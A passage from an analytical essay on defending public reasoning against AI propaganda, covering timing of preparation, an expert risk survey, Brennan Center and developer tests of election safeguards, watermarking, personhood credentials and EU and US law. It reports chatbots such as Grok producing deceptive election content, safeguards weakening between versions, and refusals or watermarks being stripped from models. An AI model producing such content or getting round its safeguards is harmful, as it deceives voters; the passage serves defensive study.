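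Early decisions can also become lasting precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to outer space, where the last major treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years and countries may reach new agreements by about 2027. AI developers are now writing the documents that describe how their models should behave. If these documents let a model flatter its users or hide its owner's instructions, later and more capable models may do the same. Bad precedents can also last. A law that covered only AI-made videos, because those caused the most alarm in 2026, could leave persuasive chatbots unregulated for decades. This condition is therefore a reason to start thinking about rules early, but only sometimes to pass them early.

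Lead time, which is how long a measure takes to work once someone decides to start it, also matters. Superintelligence might draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to negotiate it and parliaments would have to approve it. People also take years to learn a subject. A minister who has never thought about AI advice is unlikely to learn how to judge it in the week she has to decide about the power grid. Because terms of office last for years, voters may choose the people who govern during takeoff long before it begins.

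Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China promise each other a share of power and resources, whichever of them develops superintelligence first. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% if the first portion of resources matters more to it than the last. For example, if a share *x* of the world's resources is worth √*x* to a country, the guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

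Political parties are in a similar position. Before the dam referendum, neither side may know whose position the most popular chatbot will favour, so both could support a rule that it must treat them equally. A month later, the side that benefited from a slant would oppose the same rule. For some kinds of propaganda, the chance to agree on rules may already have passed. After the 2026 American midterms, for example, both parties know that a ban on AI adverts would have hurt the Republicans most.

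Finally, early work can change who gets good AI advice, and when. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States or Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public. If that is still true during takeoff, a company could have better advice than the regulator supervising it. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff before then. If only a few leaders have access to the best AI advisers, the public and the opposition would also struggle to check what those leaders do.

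### Agreeing on a method before it gives an answer

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (Forethought, 2024) adds a reason to prepare now that applies especially to public debate. People don't yet know what AI will conclude about many controversial questions, so they might agree that a method is reliable and deserves weight. Once they know its conclusions, those who dislike them will have a reason to deny that it is reliable.

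Suppose the election commission wants an AI system to estimate how likely the dam is to flood the valley below. It first tests the system on older dams, whose later history it kept out of the training data. If the predictions are good, both campaigns may agree to publish the system's estimate for the new dam and take it seriously before seeing it. If the commission instead asked for agreement after publishing the estimate, the campaign hurt by it would look for faults in the method and probably find some.

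Finnveden thinks AI makes such tests easier, because developers can control what a model has seen far better than anyone can control what a human expert has read. He also compares AI advice with the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on the executive branch's budget figures. A non-partisan body that used AI to study policy might earn similar trust, but that would take a long time, and a body that started work during the first disputed AI-era election would have no track record.

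The weak point is that people can go back on an agreement, as when a party praises an independent body and then attacks it after the first unwelcome report. Finnveden claims only that people who have publicly expressed some trust in a method may be more inclined to accept its later results. An experiment could test this by asking half the participants to judge a method before they saw its result, but neither he nor MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one. The other half of his argument is that people discount a source they think is against them. The experiment in which ChatGPT persuaded fewer people when they thought it was politically biased supports this. It also suggests that the time for agreement is running out, because many people already have opinions about which way chatbots lean.

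Forethought argues that preparation is also urgent because bad reasoning may not correct itself. People will probably use AI assistants to choose what they read, partly as a defence against manipulation. Some may ask the assistant to keep them from ever being persuaded of a view they now find repugnant, even though the view might be right. Communities could also press their members to use such filters. Someone using one might never see the argument for switching it off.

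### Work that can wait

A defender should also ask whether the work would get done without them. Better models will soon do some of it at no extra cost, and companies will do some of the rest because customers want it.

States United, for example, found factual errors about American candidates in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had commercial reasons to make its product more accurate, so a public programme to correct such errors might have finished just as they disappeared. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates remained incomplete. Users rarely notice a missing name, so companies have less reason to fix the problem.

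An election commission can roughly estimate how long a tool it builds now would be useful. If a fact-checking tool takes eight months to build, and a company will release an equally good one in twelve, the commission's tool will be useful for four months. That could justify the cost if a referendum falls within those months. If it doesn't, or if AI progress brings the commercial release forward to six months, before the commission's tool is finished, the commission would do better to write down what it needs, collect test questions and buy the commercial tool when it is released.

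Software that recognises one model's writing style is usually a poor investment because developers replace their models so often. Records of past operations, agreements to share data and trained staff remain useful whichever model comes next.

Markets are less likely to supply protection when the harm falls on people other than the customer. A campaign that buys a persuasive chatbot has no reason to pay for a feature that warns voters about it. An owner who deliberately slants a chatbot also won't want to build a tool that reveals the slant.

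### Applying the tests to the seven threats

The table applies these conditions to each threat. The judgments are rough, and they concern when to start, not how much to spend.

| Threat | Reasons to start now | Work that can wait | Start now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Covert networks of AI-run personas | Operators already use AI, and platforms, researchers and governments need time to agree on how to share data | Detectors built around one model's writing style | Yes, on cooperation and access to data |
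| 2. Persuasive one-to-one conversation | AI already out-persuades professional canvassers, and parties may accept limits more readily before one of them has a clear advantage | Detailed rankings of today's models, which developers will soon replace | Yes, on rules and regular testing |
| 3. Fabricated evidence and the liar's dividend | A forgery can appear days before a vote, and officials need practice in answering it | Software that looks for flaws in today's fake videos | Yes, on procedures and common standards |
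| 4. Steering what popular chatbots say | Owners already reach millions of people, current rules may become precedents, and nobody knows which side will benefit | Correction of ordinary factual errors, which companies want to fix anyway | Yes, with high urgency |
| 5. General distrust | Reputations take years to build, and people may reject a method after seeing its conclusions | Lessons on how to spot the current generation of fakes | Yes, on sources and methods that people can trust |
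| 6. Ideologies optimised to spread and resist correction | Personal filters could lock in beliefs early, but there is no evidence yet that AI can design such ideologies | Most countermeasures, until researchers know what they would have to counter | Only research by a few specialists |
| 7. Persuasion of decision-makers during takeoff | Leaders will have little time to learn once takeoff begins, and purchasing rules and training are slow to change | The choice of a particular AI adviser | Yes, with high urgency |

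Six of the seven threats pass the test. Any large problem is likely to include some work with a long lead time, so a defender can almost always find a reason to start on part of it. The test is therefore more useful for choosing among measures than for setting priorities among threats. For example, the threat from forged evidence justifies practising an emergency announcement now, but not buying software that will be obsolete by the next election.

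Two threats stand out because several conditions apply to each. The first is chatbot owners changing what their products say, which has already happened, and the rules on disclosing such changes are still unsettled. The second is the persuasion of decision-makers. It has left much less evidence of harm so far, but defending against it depends on people learning new habits, which they can't do during an emergency. Waiting for evidence of damage from this second threat would be a mistake, because that evidence might be a decision made on bad advice that can't be reversed.

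Of these threats, it makes most sense to delay preparing for the ideologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that technology for shaping human preferences will probably come late in the period of rapid AI progress, so preparing for it now has limited value. They would still like a few people to become experts in it, because it could affect other problems. But designing a belief that spreads well may be possible sooner than changing people's preferences directly, so those experts should also watch for early signs of such beliefs.

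How fast AI advances will change the order in which a defender should tackle these threats.

### How experts compare propaganda with other AI risks

A government must also decide how much to spend on countering propaganda compared with other dangers from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks using a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their minds between rounds after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

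For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts gave these estimates twice, first assuming no new protections against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also chose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most.

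The table shows results under business as usual for the five risks with the highest mean severity and for two others relevant to propaganda. The limits marked "at most" and "above" follow from the published rankings.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts who put it in their top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
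| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | at most 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | at most 21.6% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | at most 3.44 | above 5% | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | at most 3.44 | above 5% | 21.6% |

The 12.8% covers false information, which Saeri and colleagues defined as content that AI systems "inadvertently" generate or spread, such as a chatbot's error about a medicine. It is not the chance of a catastrophe from propaganda. Deliberate campaigns belong to a separate category, disinformation, surveillance and influence. That category ranked outside the top five for mean severity, so its mean was no higher than 3.44. Experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe between 5% and 10% with practical protections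 in place. The category is also wider than propaganda, since it includes spying and automated censorship.

Some experts also strayed from the definitions. In comments on accidental falsehoods, one expert wrote about the cost of scams, which have their own category, and another about governments that stay in power by misleading people. The 12.8% therefore probably mixes honest errors with deliberate deception. AI persuasion also appears in the definition of dangerous capabilities, which had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe. A reader therefore can't simply compare a row for propaganda with the row for weapons.

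In the question about top concerns, 22.1% of the experts named disinformation and influence as one of their three picks. Each risk would have received 12.5% if they had picked at random, so this one worried them a good deal more than the average risk. It came third, but the gap between first and fifth place was only about five percentage points, or roughly a dozen people, so a slightly different panel could easily have produced a different order.

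### What the expert estimates are worth

The findings depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. People who study AI risk for a living, or who volunteer for a survey about it, may worry more than other experts. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting contests. They also report that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so it may have missed dangers that are more obvious elsewhere. Only 71 of the experts reported expertise in false information, and only 96 in disinformation.

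The 95% interval around the 12.8% runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. That range shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not account for any error they all shared. Saeri and colleagues found the panel's estimates to be broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. But 13% and 1.3% are an order of magnitude apart, and that difference could change a government's whole budget.

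The study's scale of harm is also hard to apply to propaganda. According to MIT FutureTech, which led the study, "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" counted as minor harm to democracy. The full scale also listed nationwide disinformation as an example of severe harm, under the heading of malicious content. Experts had to use the highest level that applied, so they could rate the same campaign as minor or severe depending on which heading they thought of. It would also be hard to tell in 2030 whether trust had broken down worldwide, whereas a million deaths would be fairly clear.

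Some experts seem to have counted a problem's total damage, including damage that would have happened without AI. One comment on the loss of a shared reality listed trade wars, the war in Ukraine and disagreements during the Covid pandemic. Those have done enormous harm, but AI can have caused only a small part of it. By contrast, an expert on false information argued that the extra harm from AI has "a ceiling", because people already get misinformation from familiar sources such as television. This is similar to the view of the researchers who think demand limits misinformation more than supply does.

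Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the risks as independent, because the risks probably overlap and rise or fall together. Experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

Setting a budget also requires estimating how much each pound spent would reduce each risk. The study did not cover the cost or effectiveness of particular measures. Experts expected that practical efforts would reduce all 24 risks, and the estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for some risks that had started high, such as weapons and cyberattacks. But a high estimate has more room to fall, so this doesn't prove that those risks are the easiest to reduce.

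The study is still a useful check on extreme views, because its panel had considered many kinds of AI risk and neither treated threats to public information as trivial nor rated them clearly above weapons or concentrated power. Experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments most of the responsibility for addressing them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists disinformation among the risks that cross borders and may need international coordination. International agreements are slow, which is another reason to start early on the parts of preparation that need them.

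### Whether bad public reasoning makes every other risk worse

Someone could accept all these estimates and still put propaganda first, because a society that reasons badly may mishandle pandemics, wars and dangerous AI. Propaganda would then be responsible for part of the damage from these other threats. One expert in the Delphi study feared "the dissolution of the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes". MacAskill and Moorhouse make the more hopeful argument that better reasoning helps people with most of the other challenges that AI brings.

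The case is most convincing for the risk that AI systems escape human control. Finnveden points out that very few people want this to happen, so he thinks most of the danger comes from people underestimating a risk that turns out to be real. They would be less likely to do so if they had excellent advice that they trusted. Somebody also has to judge whether a powerful AI system is safe to use, and a company that wants to sell it could use persuasive AI to influence that judgment. The case for waiting overlooks this because it treats alignment and propaganda as separate problems.

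How large the effect is depends on several things that the slogan leaves out. A rough calculation is

extra risk = risk from other causes × share that depends on public judgment × how much worse that judgment makes it × propaganda's share of the worsening.

AI propaganda could make disasters from other causes more likely by worsening public reasoning. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose other causes carry a 20% chance of disaster, and half of that risk depends on how well the public reasons. Suppose also that worse reasoning raises this half by a fifth, and that AI propaganda is responsible for half of the increase. Propaganda would then add 20% × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one percentage point, to the risk of disaster. That would be a very serious harm, even if propaganda never did any direct damage. But if only a tenth of the risk from other causes depended on public reasoning, propaganda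 would add 0.2 points.

That share must vary widely between risks. In a pandemic, a vaccine saves few lives if most people refuse it, so public opinion matters a great deal. The security of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses depends mostly on its staff and inspectors. One false report to the chief inspector might weaken that security, even though a campaign that shifted ten million voters' opinion of the dam by a point would not affect it.

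It is just as uncertain how much propaganda contributes to the problem. People also ignore good evidence out of habit, self-interest or lack of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the pace of change to make it hard for leaders to choose between conflicting advice, even when much of it is accurate. Eliminating propaganda would not give those leaders more time to decide.

Other risks, like propaganda, can make the rest worse. A government that can't regulate AI will handle most AI dangers badly, and experts in the Delphi study gave governance failure about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competition between developers could lead all of them to neglect safety. Either risk could be ranked first for the same reason as propaganda. Giving propaganda extra weight for its effect on other risks could also count the same harm twice, because some of the experts had already included wars and pandemics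 when they rated the loss of a shared reality.

If AI improves reasoning overall, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a ban that reduced propaganda could still make other risks worse by stopping people from using good AI advice.

So the argument is a sound reason to care about public reasoning, but it doesn't justify every measure against propaganda. It most strongly supports protecting the people who will handle the other risks, and the sources those people rely on. A country may have only a few hundred such people, including its health minister, its laboratory inspectors and the officials who decide whether to release a powerful model. Bad advice to them could do more damage than a thousand fake accounts arguing about the dam.

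## Restricting the makers and carriers of propaganda

Defenders can try to keep propaganda from reaching people or help people deal with it when it arrives. In their 2023 report on language models and influence operations, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues sorted possible defences by which of four stages they target: building a model, getting access to it, spreading the content, or getting people to believe it. They judged each defence by whether it was technically possible, whether anyone was likely to adopt it, what harm it might do and how much it would help, and no single one looked sufficient.

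The models they discussed are long out of date, but the stages are still a good way to organise the options. The table covers the first three. The lead times for laws come from past cases, and the others are rough estimates.

| Stage | Measure | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the model | Training it to refuse | Months, usually until the next release |
| Access | Filters and stricter usage rules | Weeks to months |
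| Access | Banning accounts | Days, once a company has investigators |
| Spreading | Limits on message volume | Weeks |
| Spreading | Action against coordinated accounts | Days or weeks per network, but a year or more to build a team |
| Spreading | Provenance marks that most platforms can read | Several years |
| Spreading | Proof that an account belongs to a person | Several years |
| All three | New laws | Two to five years, and often a court case afterwards |

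### Training models to refuse

One measure at the first stage is to restrict the chips needed to train large models. This might slow a government that wanted to build its own model, but most propagandists can rent or download one.

Developers can also train a model to refuse. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked three older models to argue for them in the style of propaganda. A classifier that agreed closely with human experts labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. Telling GPT-4o beforehand to be factual and never write propaganda made no difference, because it still obeyed the later request.

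Extra training worked better. The researchers made pairs of articles on the same claim, one propagandistic and one plain, and trained Llama to prefer the plain one. The most effective method adds a penalty of log(1 + 1/*r*), where *r* is the model's odds of writing the plain version divided by its odds of writing the propagandistic one. The penalty falls as *r* rises, from about 2.3 when *r* is 1/9 to about 0.1 when *r* is 9, so training pushes the model towards the plain version.

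But the classifier learned to recognise a style, which included name-calling, appeals to fear and flag-waving. It might well classify the government's advert for the dam as plain, because the advert gives correct figures and leaves out the flooded villages. In persuasion experiments, instructing a model to supply facts usually made it more persuasive, so a developer who trained a model only to avoid this style could leave it able to produce the more effective kind of propaganda.

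### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center tested how AI tools handled falsehoods about American elections. Ahmed worked on the study, which had three parts. In the first, the researchers put false claims to six chatbots while posing as believers in election conspiracy theories, borrowing from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. All six chatbots rejected the claims, even under pressure. Larry Norden, another researcher on the study, told Hendrix that this surprised him because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

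The chatbots were less reliable on details, and half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing one election worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

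The second part tested whether the tools would make fake evidence. The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for deceptive images and other media. Most refused, but Grok wrote them, at first explaining that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." Every tool that then received the prompts produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some tools partly refused, leaving out the detail that made a scene incriminating, but another company's tool then added it.

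In the third part, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports on a second round of image tests, conducted in October on six generators. Only one company had made real improvements. The table combines Ahmed's description with details from EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

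| Tool | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes, and its fast version removed a "fictional" mark from a fake memo | Drew cartoons instead, and its slower version refused to make the memo |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
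| The other three | Made fakes | Changed little |

The tests show what someone could get from these tools, but not how many people tried or how many voters saw the results. They also show that safeguards can weaken from one version of a product to the next. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes the same change in AI video, where platforms that once treated public figures as off-limits were normalizing videos of them. Election officials therefore can't assume that a tool will still refuse a request it refused a few months earlier.

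### What the developers reported

Developers' accounts of their own safeguards agree with the Brennan Center's findings where the two overlap. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, describes a new rule that makes the image generator respond to requests for images of election interference with cartoons. The Brennan Center found that the rule worked when it ran tests in October. OpenAI also added live results from the Associated Press and voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit organisation that compiles it with election officials.

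Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) is more useful for judging text because it gives numbers. The company tested its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600. The legitimate requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

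Longer conversations that imitated an influence operation were harder for the models. Opus responded appropriately in 94% of them and Sonnet in 90%. A determined operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would give the operator about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an inappropriate response may be of little use to the operator. Each failed attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

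Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that even these two models would need substantial human direction.

Anthropic makes no image generators, so its good results do not cover images, where the Brennan Center found the worst failures. Other developers had published much less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Google's election page did not discuss how it prevents its image and video tools from making deceptive content, and that Meta's statement did not describe safeguards for its AI models. These are the two companies whose image tools had become easier to misuse by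 October. xAI had no clear election policy.

Outsiders can repeat some of these tests because Anthropic has published its method and data for measuring political bias. Developers don't all run the same test of election misuse, so a regulator can't yet compare one developer with another.

### Banning accounts

Banning a user removes their access, whereas refusing a request blocks only that request. OpenAI (2025) looks for patterns of behaviour as well as individual exchanges, because most of a propagandist's requests look harmless on their own. Many people have good reason to ask for a translation or a short comment about tariffs, but few have good reason to ask for fifty comments in the voices of fifty invented voters.

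Developers also see evidence that social media platforms don't. In a case from OpenAI's June 2026 report, the Chinese operators who tried to influence a YouTuber used ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid discovery. Developers can share such evidence. In 2024, OpenAI banned the accounts behind the Iranian operation Storm-2035 and shared what it knew. Meta then confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network.

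Propaganda operators often return after a developer bans them. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five banned accounts that had written material for Storm-2035 and another Iranian operation, both of which the company had disrupted the year before. A Russian operation returned too. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a marketing company probably ran the operation, which also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. A ban by one developer does little to hinder such a firm if it already has an account with another.

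Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. Only one of the cases, which involved copying a model's abilities, used Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards may have kept propagandists away from these models, or propagandists may have found the cheaper models good enough.

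### How open-weight models limit these safeguards

Refusals, filters and bans all depend on the developer's control of the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no account to ban and runs it on a computer the developer doesn't monitor, without the filters on the developer's servers. The model still has its refusals, but a user can remove them with further training, which is also how Jose and colleagues added them.

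Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A safeguard that works only on closed models therefore delays access to a new ability by about three months. If the same lag applied to running influence campaigns, an open-weight model would have matched Anthropic's April results by about July.

The lag in persuasion could be longer or shorter than that. There is no lag for much propaganda, because a small Llama model with persuasion training already matched a version of GPT-4o in experiments, and fake comments don't require the best model available.

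Closed-model safeguards are still worthwhile. Many operators use ChatGPT or Claude even though they could download an open model, presumably because it is easier, and this exposes them to detection. If progress accelerates, three months could also separate a model that needs constant direction from one that can run a campaign alone. That would be enough time for a platform to tighten its posting limits, but not for a parliament to pass a law. Measures against the spread of content work equally well whether the model is open or closed.

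Spreading content is also where operators most often fail. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told NPR in 2024 that AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way.

### Provenance marks and labels

A provenance mark shows where a piece of media came from or that AI made it. The two main kinds are C2PA and SynthID, and OpenAI now uses both. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record to the file, and the signature reveals whether anyone has altered the record. The record can include details such as which tool made the image, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the image itself. The pattern can survive a screenshot but carries less information.

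Text is harder to mark. In one well-known method, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves before each word, and slightly favours one half. A checker with the key counts the favoured words. Ordinary text should contain about half, so the strength of the evidence is

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *g* the number from the favoured half. If 70% of tokens are favoured, a 1,000-token article scores 12.6, which would practically never happen by chance. A 40-token post scores only 2.5, and about one human post in 175 would score as high. The method is therefore far better at identifying a long fake article than a fake comment. A propagandist can also erase the mark by having another model rephrase the text.

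People who want to remove marks from images pose the same difficulty. Suppose a site receives 1,000 AI-made images, 900 from people who leave the mark on and 100 from forgers who strip it. The site's software detects 90% of the images but none of the forgeries. Viewers may then trust the forgeries more, because they carry no label. Bernard notes that OpenAI warns users of its checking tool that people can strip the signals.

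An intact mark helps only if someone checks for it. Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required large providers to put provenance data in the images their tools make and to offer a free detection tool. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots weren't checking for this data. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the one exception, and that it read the marks, identified more fakes and indicated when it was unsure. The law doesn't require companies to use marks that their competitors' tools can read. From January 2027, it will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find.

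Visible labels don't depend on software, but people have to notice them. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the Republican advert in which an AI-made James Talarico read his old posts carried the label "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a bottom corner of the screen.

Marking genuine footage may be more useful than marking fakes. If a camera digitally signed its recording of an opposition leader taking a bribe, he would find the footage harder to dismiss as AI-made, and a forger could not produce the same camera's signature without its key. This works only once many cameras can sign recordings and many viewers expect signatures. A signature also shows only where footage came from, so a real photograph of a flood at one dam would pass every check even if a propaganda campaign captioned it as a flood at another.

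### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Goldstein and colleagues also considered requiring people to prove they are human before they post. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which let people do this without revealing their names. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. They can then use cryptography to show a platform that they hold a valid credential, without showing which one. The platform can limit each credential to one account, and two platforms can't compare records to find out that they share a user.

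This would make the 500 invented farmers much more expensive. An operator would need 500 real people to lend their credentials. If each charged $5 a month (an invented price), the operator would pay $2,500 a month before posting anything. More importantly, any of the 500 could talk to a journalist, which would bring back a risk that operators had avoided by using language models instead of hiring people.

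A credential can't show who writes an account's posts. Its holder might let AI do all the writing, which many honest people also do. Poor countries may have many people willing to rent out a credential, and a hostile government could issue thousands to people who don't exist. Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Platforms lose users when signing up becomes harder, and people without identity papers could be shut out of online discussion. Dissidents would have to trust that the issuer couldn't trace them.

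A town could start with a smaller version. If it invites comments on the dam, it can ask for proof of residence and count only comments from verified residents as local opinion, while still reading the rest. This would take weeks to set up and would protect the officials most likely to mistake a fake crowd for a real one.

### Limiting how much anyone can send

Platforms can cap how often an account may post, reply or forward. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. It reported that the number of such messages then fell by 70%. The limit didn't require anyone to judge whether a message was true, but it slowed true messages too. The fall in forwarding also doesn't show how many people changed their beliefs.

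Posting caps work only if accounts are scarce. If each account is limited to 20 posts a day, an operator with 500 accounts can publish 10,000 posts a day, and can double that by opening 500 more. Caps are therefore much more effective when a platform also restricts new accounts or asks for proof of personhood.

Developers can limit volume as well. OpenAI bans using its products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but lets campaigns use them for planning, translation and everyday writing. A regulator could also limit the speed and length of a campaign chatbot's replies, since AI lost its lead over coached debaters under such limits. That would protect voters from getting more claims than they can check, but it would also give less information to voters who wanted it.

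### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, for example by sharing the same links within seconds or logging in from the same device. A single signal produces too many false alarms. Suppose a platform has ten million accounts, of which 500 are fake, and a signal that catches 95% of fakes but also wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts. That signal would flag 475 fakes and about 100,000 genuine accounts. Requiring three independent signals of this quality would still catch about 429 fakes but flag only about ten genuine accounts.

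In practice, signals of coordination are rarely independent. Members of a farmers' union might all share the same article from the same office network minutes after their leader sends it round. AI-run personas can vary their wording and timing to avoid resembling each other. Investigators can still look for things that are hard to vary, such as payments, devices and the accounts' shared goal. Tips from AI developers help because they can also reveal things that are hard to vary.

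This work depends on people and access to data, and both have been declining in American elections. According to EconoTimes, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed six platforms and found that they had moved some election work from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and users. Researchers had little or no access to those systems. NewsGuard counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, and 57% of those appearances were on X. The count doesn't establish that all the claims were AI-made, so better AI detection might not have stopped them all.

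Cooperation between officials and companies has also weakened. Norden told Hendrix that the federal government had stopped supporting a centre where election officials and companies shared information about threats. Many officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust it. In 2024 the leading AI companies promised at the Munich Security Conference to protect elections, but Norden could no longer find the website with the agreement, or any recent report on progress. Governments could restore the money within a year. Rebuilding trust would probably take longer, because the people election officials used to work with have left.

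### The European Union's rules

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

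Those conditions make the ban much harder to apply to propaganda than to a fraudster's chatbot. A chatbot that argues for the dam with true but selected facts may not deceive anyone. Even if it deceived voters by inventing facts, a regulator would still have to show that voting Yes was a significant harm to the voter or someone else.

The Act's labelling rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-made media and text. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give companies until 2 December 2026 to add the marks to the output of generators that were already on the market.

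A third set of rules treats AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so their makers must assess risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The same negotiators postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. They may matter most for campaign chatbots. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the labelling rules took more than five years to arrive.

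### American laws and the courts

The United States has no general federal law on AI in campaign adverts. OpenAI supports a Senate bill that would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates, and another that would produce guidelines for election offices. Bernard points out that neither bill seems to place any burden on companies whose models make the content.

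By the end of 2025, 28 states had passed laws on political deepfakes. Most require a disclosure, while a few, including Texas and Minnesota, ban some deepfakes shortly before an election. The broadest laws have done badly in court. One California law prohibited people from distributing deceptive election content, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advert using an imitation of her voice, sued, and X joined the challenge to the platform law. In 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the distribution law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both laws, the distribution law because it violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the platform law because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

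A federal judge ruled against Hawaii's law in January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. X has also sued Minnesota over its ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so states may face federal lawsuits as well as private ones.

Narrower laws have better prospects. Rules that make a campaign disclose its own use of AI resemble the sponsorship notices that American political adverts have long carried. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about how and when to vote. California has banned using undisclosed bots to influence votes since 2019, although the law can do little about operators in other countries.

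Regulators can act much faster when an existing law applies. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices fall under the existing restrictions on robocalls. By comparison, California's AI Transparency Act took effect almost two years after the governor signed it.

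### A law against AI persuasion

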